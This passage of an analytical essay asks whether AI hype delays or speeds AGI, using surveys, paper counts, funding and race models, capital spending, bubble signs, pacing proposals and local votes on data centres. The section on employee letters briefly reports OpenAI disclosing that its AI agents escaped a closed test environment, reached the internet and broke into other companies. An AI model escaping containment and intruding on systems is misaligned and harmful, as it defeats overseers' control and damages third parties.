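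Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a rough measure of the trend. It scores leading developers out of 100 on what they disclose, including about data, computing and the use of their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers changed the questions and the list of companies between those editions, which may explain part of the fall. Disclosing information about a product is also different from publishing research. A direct measure would need a list of discoveries that the companies kept secret, which outsiders can't compile.

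In remarks quoted in *Is AI about to enter a period of stagnation* (2024), LeCun recommended that laboratories publish their research because outside researchers help to tell good work from bad. Scientists can deceive themselves about their own ideas, he argued, and a company that keeps its results secret may spend years on a mistake.

Secrecy does cause delays, but the one well-documented case suggests that they are short. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of roughly similar ability, along with a paper describing how to train it, so the secret lasted about four months. Knowing that such a model was possible must have helped DeepSeek, and other secrets may last longer. But delays of four months would add up to five years only if there were fifteen of them, each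 holding up the next step. Secrecy also doesn't delay the company that made the discovery, which can start on the next step at once.

### How narrow research has become

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research. Twenty-four researchers wrote it and another 475 people answered a survey, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter led by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, reports that 79% of respondents disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matched reality, and 74% agreed that hype was driving research directions. Another 12% thought theoretical work was suffering, and 4% thought fewer students were interested in academic research.

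The 74% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Respondents chose which themes to answer, and only 36%, or about 170 people, chose this one. The 74% is therefore about 127 people, roughly a quarter of everyone who took the survey. People annoyed by hype were presumably more likely to choose a theme about it, a bias Brooks's chapter warns about. The question was also leading: "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?" And hype can drive research in a good direction, so even a perfect survey on this question would not show a delay.

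Press coverage went further than the report. Gizmodo's *AI experts say we're on the wrong path to achieving human-like AI* attributes its verdict to "a panel of hundreds" of researchers, confusing the panel with the survey respondents. The headline did reflect a survey finding that 76% of those who answered the questions on AGI thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. The survey predates nearly all the results in the table above, and some respondents might well answer differently now.

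Paper counts, unlike surveys, don't depend on who chose to answer. Senator searched the proceedings of AAAI's annual conference for titles containing "Large Language Model" or "LLM". There was one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. At the first AAAI conference, in 1980, eight titles contained "expert" or "expert system", though the conference was far smaller then.

The rise was very steep, but it started from almost nothing. The 2025 conference accepted about 3,000 papers in its main track, so fewer than one title in ten named LLMs. Many other papers must have used LLMs without naming them in the title, and a count of titles doesn't separate work that improves LLMs from work that criticises them. Even if the true share were three times as high, most of the conference would still have been about something else. "Everyone is just doing LLMs" was an exaggeration, at least for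 academic research. It was also an exaggeration for funding. Freethink's article, which is sympathetic to Chollet, puts generative AI's share of AI funding in 2023 at nearly half.

In *A Narrowing of AI Research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) measured variety more directly, using the text of AI papers on a popular preprint site to work out how widely the topics were spread. Variety had stopped growing in recent years, although the number of papers was rising quickly. Papers with authors from companies covered a narrower range of topics than university papers and had more influence on later work. Company researchers also specialised in the methods that need the most data and computing.

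That study supports the general worry about crowding out, but it fits poorly with Chollet's version. Its data end before ChatGPT's release, so the stagnation began before the LLM boom, and neural networks of every kind had already displaced other methods. OpenAI's hype can at most have continued a process already under way. Researchers may also have had a good reason to move to neural networks, having seen them outperform other methods.

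### Two approaches and one budget

A small calculation shows when concentration would delay AGI. Suppose there are two approaches, each with a 50% chance of being the right one, and nobody knows which. The right one leads to AGI after 10 units of progress, and the other never does. Each additional dollar helps less than the one before, so yearly progress is the square root of yearly funding:

*years needed = 10 ÷ √funding*

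The field has 1 unit of funding a year. If it splits the money evenly, each approach gets 0.5 and AGI takes 10 ÷ √0.5, or 14.1 years, whichever approach is right. If it puts everything into the first approach, AGI takes 10 years when that approach is right. When it is wrong, researchers find out only after completing it in 10 years, and they need 10 more for the other approach. The average of these two cases is 15 years.

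| How the field spends its money | First approach right | First approach wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits it evenly | 14.1 years | 14.1 years | 14.1 years |
| Backs the first approach, then switches | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| The same, but notices the failure 5 years late | 10 | 25 | 17.5 |
| Hype triples the money for the first approach | 5.8 | 15.8 | 10.8 |
| Hype triples it, and the field notices the failure 5 years late | 5.8 | 20.8 | 13.3 |
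| Hype triples it, and disappointed funders then halve the money for the second | 5.8 | 19.9 | 12.8 |

Concentration alone adds less than a year of delay here. The delay grows when people are slow to admit that the favoured approach has failed. If the field switches promptly, 20% more funding for the first approach makes the average wait shorter than under an even split. With three times the funding, the field would have to overlook the failure for nearly seven years before hype caused any delay. So hype causes delay in this way only if people recognise the failure late and little new money comes in, but the LLM boom has brought in an enormous amount.

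The answer depends on the assumptions. If progress were proportional to funding, an even split would take 20 years, and backing one approach would be better even without hype. If the favoured approach had a 60% chance of being right, backing it would also beat an even split, by a few weeks. The two approaches share chips, data and people, and the ARC entries of 2026 combine them, but the calculation ignores this. Sharing would shorten the time in every row, including the even split, so it doesn't by itself favour concentration.

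It is reasonable to worry that a better approach to AI would be recognised late. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that an idea can win because it suits the computers and software of the time, and that a better idea may look worse because suitable machines don't exist. Neural networks had this problem until researchers began running them on graphics chips. Today's data centres suit the large networks their owners already use, so a rival approach could now be in the same position. A company that has spent $100 billion on data centres is also unlikely to be the first to announce that it needs a different approach. Other methods gained ground after expert systems failed in the 1980s, but by then companies had spent years adding rules to those systems.

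Tests such as ARC help researchers recognize the limits of an approach sooner, which may turn out to be Chollet's main contribution. They gave an early, public sign that bigger models were not improving at something important, and companies responded. The prize also attracted 1,455 teams and 90 papers in 2025, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and 8,466 teams and 708 papers in 2026, according to Faisal.

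### The argument after the results of 2026

Chollet's claim that LLMs are an off-ramp on the path to AGI was stronger in June 2024 than it is now. LLM-based systems have since mastered two of the three ARC tests, scored between half and full marks on the third depending on the software around them, and proved major theorems. Judged by performance, they are clearly closer to AGI than the systems of 2024, whether or not they merely imitate understanding, and we wouldn't expect that progress if LLMs led away from AGI.

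The neglect of reasoning may have delayed reasoning models by roughly two years and eight months at most. Knoop recalled on the podcast that the first paper on "chain of thought", which showed that LLMs do better when they write out their steps, appeared in January 2022. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024. The limit assumes that, without the rush to build bigger models, someone could have trained a reasoning model the day after the 2022 paper. The true delay is surely shorter, because researchers first needed stronger base models, which the rush supplied. This limit applies only to an ingredient that researchers have since found, and there may be others that they have not.

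As his best remaining defence, Chollet could argue that a more varied field would have found reasoning sooner and would by now have found the next missing piece, perhaps Sutton's continual learning. Nothing LLMs have achieved can rule this out, but the same argument could be made however well they did. To make it testable, a defender would have to name the missing piece in advance, as Chollet did in 2024.

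The prize's organisers are trying to do that again with ARC-AGI-4, which they plan to launch in early 2027. It will require new ideas, whereas the earlier tests could be solved by applying known ones. Chollet's argument will look much stronger if LLM-based systems stall on it for several years while a different method succeeds, but the first two replacement tests lasted less than two years each.

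A defender can also point to efficiency. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a puzzle solver they built without a neural network. It searches for the shortest program that accounts for the examples. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each, over 5,000 times less than the best entries of 2025, whose scores on the private puzzles were in a similar range. Combined with that year's winning neural entry, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. Small networks have also done well. Faisal mentions one with 76 million adjustable connections that scored 35.69%, while Frieder's model had 176 billion before pruning, more than two thousand times as many. Case and Danger got this far as a team of two using a neglected method, which suggests that the field may have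 missed some easy progress.

The result does not suggest a delay of five to ten years. A score of 13% is far below 91%, and Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic methods. Anthropic's Claude models also helped them with both the code and the research, so LLMs contributed to the kind of work they were said to be crowding out.

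## How hype speeds development and how it provokes resistance

In the example of two approaches, concentrating on one caused little delay once hype had tripled the funding. The argument that hype brings AGI sooner also relies on this extra funding. AI research is expensive, and investors would fund less of it if they expected only what the evidence supported. But the extra funding has to continue, and the claims that attract investors can also alarm voters, officials and the companies' own staff.

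### How a promise becomes a requirement

In *Promising Technology* (1993), the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described how a technical promise becomes an obligation. An engineer says something will soon be possible. Funders and companies put it on their agendas, and other people start to plan around it. The engineer then has to deliver, and a rival who ignores the promise risks being left behind. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) brings such research together. It treats expectations as a cause of technical change as well as a forecast of it, because they attract money, justify choices and coordinate people who may never meet.

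Computer chips are the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps based on that pace, so the makers of lenses, chemicals and machines knew what they would have to supply for each step. A supplier that planned for slower progress risked having nothing to sell. The prediction held for decades partly because thousands of people worked to a timetable based on it.

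Coordination can't make an impossible promise come true. Japan's Fifth Generation project also united companies and researchers around an expectation, but it never produced the reasoning machines it promised. Moore based his prediction on several years of data, so it wasn't hype. The sociology therefore gives good reason to think that expectations speed up technology, but much less reason to think that inflated expectations speed it up more than accurate ones do.

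### From expectations to better models

Expectations of profit from AI attract capital, which pays for chips, data centres and staff. Companies use these to train better models, which raise expectations again. The best-documented step is capital spending, meaning money spent on long-lasting assets such as buildings and computers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks this spending at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

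| Year | Capital spending by the four companies |
|---|---|
| 2024 | About $250 billion |
| 2025 | A little over $400 billion |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion, by the companies' own forecasts |
| 2027 | About $1 trillion, by Fitzgerald's estimate |

In the third quarter of 2026, the four spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Some of that has nothing to do with AI. Amazon spent about $79 billion, of which about $51 billion went to its cloud business and much of the rest to things like warehouses. A lot of the AI money pays for computers that answer customers' questions, which helps research only through the revenue it brings in.

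Extra money speeds up progress less when computing capacity and researchers are scarce. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such an offer moves a researcher from one company to another without adding anyone to the field, though it may persuade more students to study AI, who will be able to contribute some years later.

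Still, the last step, that more computing leads to better models, seems well supported. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took 10,000 AI agents working at once, and few organisations could have paid for them without the boom.

Spending is an effect of hype only if accurate expectations would not have justified it, and some of this spending meets demand that already exists. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that revenue rose 48% at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, and more than doubled at Google Cloud. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," said Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood. Fitzgerald also counted how often each company mentioned superintelligence when reporting its results, and found no mentions at Amazon or Google. This is weak evidence that they avoid hype, because companies tend to speak more cautiously to investors in formal settings.

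Other spending depends on forecasts. Amazon thinks its cloud business could reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. Meta concedes that its AI system Muse takes a lot of computing to run, and expects it to become profitable after its efficiency improves tenfold over the next year. Either forecast may come true, but neither company could prove its forecast in October 2026.

### A race between two countries

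Governments have their own reasons to hurry. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) analyse these reasons with a simple mathematical model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They work at RAND, a California research organisation that advises governments. In their model, two countries choose simultaneously between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to reducing risk, and one of them is certain to build AGI first.

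The winner receives a payoff *A* and the other country receives *B*. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance *x* of winning, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for disasters such as losing control of the AI or a war between great powers. Accelerating against a slower rival then pays when:

*(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c*

Suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20, and the slower country has a 30% chance of winning. The left side is then 0.2 × 80, or 16. If the harm from disaster is 10, each country can expect the following payoffs.

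| | The rival keeps to the baseline | The rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the baseline | 60 | 34 |
| Accelerate | 66 | 50 |

Each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 50, though both would get 60 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If disaster is counted as a loss of 30, a country that accelerates alone gets only 46, so mutual restraint is stable as long as each side trusts the other. Without that trust, both may race, because a country that holds back while its rival accelerates gets only 14. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries will have reason to accelerate until they share an understanding of the risks and can check each other's behaviour.

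Hype can change the outcome by changing what governments believe. In this example, restraint is possible with a disaster cost of 20. If both governments come to believe that winning is worth 140 instead of 100, the left side rises to 24 and they race. Exaggerated warnings make restraint more likely by raising the disaster cost that governments expect.

Claims that AGI is imminent also make governments that believe them harder to hold back. In a second version of the model, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, earning some return from ordinary AI in the meantime. With a disaster cost of 10 and a 10% chance of AGI each round, a country will stick to the baseline if that earns it about 0.7 more per round than accelerating. At a 50% chance, the baseline must earn it 6 more. In practice, accelerating probably earns more before AGI arrives, because faster developers have better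 models to sell. In that case, the countries would accelerate at either probability.

The model shows why countries would want to race, but it can't show that racing brings AGI sooner, because the chance of AGI in each round is fixed. Acceleration changes only who wins and how dangerous the result is. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries assess the risks and rewards the same way. They acknowledge that the real race involves companies and more than two states, and that a few small accidents might turn the public against AI and slow everyone down.

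### What a bubble leaves behind

A boom may speed up progress even if it ends badly. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez argued that new technologies often spread this way. Speculators pay for more equipment than anyone needs, prices crash, and the equipment then stays in use for decades. Britain's railway shares lost more than half their value after 1845, but people went on using the tracks. American telephone companies laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s, and many went bankrupt, but internet companies later used the cheap capacity.

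AI chips do not last as long as railway tracks. Alphabet, Google's parent company, put about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went into data centres, which it expects to last seven to 40 years. If a company spends $100 billion in those proportions and then stops, $65 billion of the equipment it bought will have no value in its accounts after six years. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that such estimates of equipment life were too long, because new chips come out every two or three years.

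The objection is strong for shareholders but weaker for research. Old chips still work, and their owners can rent them out while computing is scarce. A crash would end the scarcity, but bankrupt owners might then rent out chips for little more than the cost of electricity, which would help university researchers. Buildings and power connections last longer than chips, and researchers keep what they have learned. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can also keep it, even if the company that trained it fails.

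### Is there a bubble?

In a bubble, investors pay more for something than its later profits can justify. A bubble is hard to identify before those profits arrive or fail to, but by late 2026 there were several warning signs.

One is borrowing. The big technology companies used to pay for data centres out of their profits. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left over after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Amazon's went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, according to Chittum. Companies have filled the gap by selling bonds, including a 100-year bond from Alphabet. They have also committed to future purchases, which at Alphabet alone totalled $924 billion at the end of September.

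In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer that buys its products. In September 2025, for example, the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, and those chips cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, but in effect it has swapped $3 billion of goods for a stake in its customer. The sales are real, since the chips exist and do useful work. But if the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

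Share prices reflected these worries in November. On November 20 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 3.7%, to more than 10% below its recent high (Rennison, 2026, *Stocks Skid Into a Correction, as A.I. Worries Intensify*). Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading the day before, lost 9.1%. *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the mood on Wall Street that day. AI shares had partly recovered by December 1 (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December*). On December 4 they fell again after a report that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets, and Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, dropped to its lowest price in more than three years (The Straits Times, 2026, *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*).

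These movements are a poor guide to whether AI works. Part of the fall came from a leadership crisis at Nvidia and a report that it would file its accounts late. Alphabet's shares had dropped almost 13% in one day in October because its search business and total earnings disappointed investors, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. OpenAI may have set itself very ambitious targets.

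People who doubt there is a bubble note that the companies leading this boom are very profitable, whereas many internet companies of the 1990s made no profit, and that customers are waiting for computing capacity that Microsoft can't yet supply. But some of those customers are AI companies spending investors' money, so if investors lost confidence, demand would fall along with share prices.

Bubble forecasts also have a poor record. Grotteria and Othen (2026), of London Business School and Cambridge University, used language models to analyse about 486,000 articles published in *The Economist* since 1843. They put the probability of an AI bubble in September 2026 at roughly 97%. Their method implies a 20% chance of a major crash within six months of a reported bubble, but crashes have followed only 5.7% of the time.

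AI could be in a bubble and still be as important as its promoters say, as railways were. Falling share prices would delay AGI only if they led to less research and computing. They didn't in the summer of 2026. South Korea's main share index fell 44% in 40 days, largely because of two companies that make memory chips for AI, but the four American companies still raised their spending forecasts in July. Their latest forecasts date from October, before the worst of the falls in American share prices. With little free cash left, the companies depend more on lenders' confidence than they did a year ago.

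### What a fall in spending would do

If the four companies cut their 2026 spending by two-thirds, they would spend roughly what they did in 2024. That year was hardly an AI winter, since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models then. But the same budget might achieve less today, because each new generation of models has tended to need much more computing than the last.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how slower growth in computing would delay AI progress. They measured progress by how long the tasks that AI can complete would take a skilled person. Task length and computing both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and they inferred that the two growth rates are proportional. If so, halving the growth rate of computing would double the time it takes for task length to double. Using OpenAI's own projections, in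 which computing grows more slowly in later years, they found that AI would reliably complete month-long tasks seven years later than the earlier trend suggested.

Slower growth alone would cause this large delay of seven years, even without a crash. But the estimate assumes that better software cannot keep progress going while computing lags. That assumption looks less safe now that AI does a growing share of AI research. The recent acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's pretraining score also fits badly with a steady relationship between computing and progress.

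The extra progress made during a boom would also offset part of the slowdown after a bust, as in the earlier boom-and-bust calculation, so only the remainder would count as delay caused by hype.

### Employees and executives ask for brakes

Political resistance could slow AI even while investors remain enthusiastic. On July 28, 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Dario Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 by the next. The letter asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but it did not call for an immediate slowdown.

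OpenAI supported the idea in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, saying it expects that "at some point in the future" AI development may move so fast that the world has to pace it. Both the letter and the statement required little sacrifice, because neither committed anyone to wait. But many of the signatories own shares in companies that a slowdown would hurt, so they had some financial reason not to sign.

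They also had evidence from recent events. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists several, including the flaws that Claude Mythos found in widely used software. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. On July 21, a week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies. Such an admission is more believable than a boast because it is embarrassing for a company that sells AI agents.

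Amodei went further at the end of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it, and proposes principles for a law. The most novel would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has itself adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*).

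The delay to training could be a costly signal, if Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start. The 14 days are less convincing because they are at most a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require. Investors did not seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news.

The legal wait might delay AI less than it sounds. Suppose a much stronger model appears once a year for four years, and each has a 90-day wait. Researchers could keep using the older model in the meantime. If the new one would have doubled their speed, each wait would set them back 45 days. That adds up to six months over the four years, compared with almost a year if all work on the next model stopped during each wait. The delay would be longer if new models made research much more than twice as fast, which is the situation Amodei is worried about.

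The plan met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called it "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulators to serve the industry's interests, for example through rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

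Mandatory tests and assessments could well have that effect. The waiting period is a less obvious example, because it would bind the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Sacks's charge is also about Amodei's motives, which leaves open whether a wait would make AI safer. As an investor in technology companies, Sacks has his own interest in avoiding new rules.

### The votes against data centres

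Local resistance has had more immediate results. On November 3, 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count, and opponents of the industry won nearly all of them (Political Wire, 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that opponents cited electricity and other utility bills, water use, and air pollution. Fear of superintelligence was not the main complaint. People could object to an aluminium smelter on the same grounds, so these objections don't depend on what people think of AI companies' forecasts. Some opponents may also have disliked AI, but a vote on a building permit doesn't distinguish between these motives.

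The results probably exaggerate how widespread the opposition is, because a measure reaches the ballot only where enough people already care. A developer turned away by one town can often build in another. National politics may matter more. Shares fell sharply after that day's midterm elections because investors feared that Democratic gains would slow construction (Almazora, *Markets plunge*, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, though they have yet to pass anything (Parekh, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, 2026).

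### Delay from hype and delay from accurate warnings

A delay would be due to hype if Congress required it because a company had invented or exaggerated a danger to make its product sound powerful. If Congress required a delay because OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies, the cause would be the break-in, since people would have had the same reason to act even if they had never heard any hype about AI.

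Hype may explain only part of the voting against data centres. The complaints about bills and water concern real effects, which accurate claims about AI would not have removed. But if hype leads companies to build more data centres than their customers need, it also causes some of the noise, pollution and electricity demand that people are voting against. Nobody has estimated how many of the disputed projects would exist without hype. Most of the projects could probably find customers as long as Microsoft and others are short of computing power.

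Boasts about AI can alarm people as easily as warnings can. When Greg Brockman says that we may be in the AGI era, he may attract investors but also make office workers fear for their jobs. Most Americans in Pew's June survey were more concerned than excited about AI, and companies that call their products revolutionary have presumably added to that concern. The workers' fear may still be reasonable, because a company's claims can be true even when they serve its interests.

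Exaggeration can also weaken justified efforts to slow AI development. People can take repeated warnings less seriously when the products go on sale soon afterwards, as Gary Marcus's reaction to Mythos showed. If officials treat every warning as advertising, they may ignore an accurate one, and AGI would then arrive sooner than if they had believed the companies.
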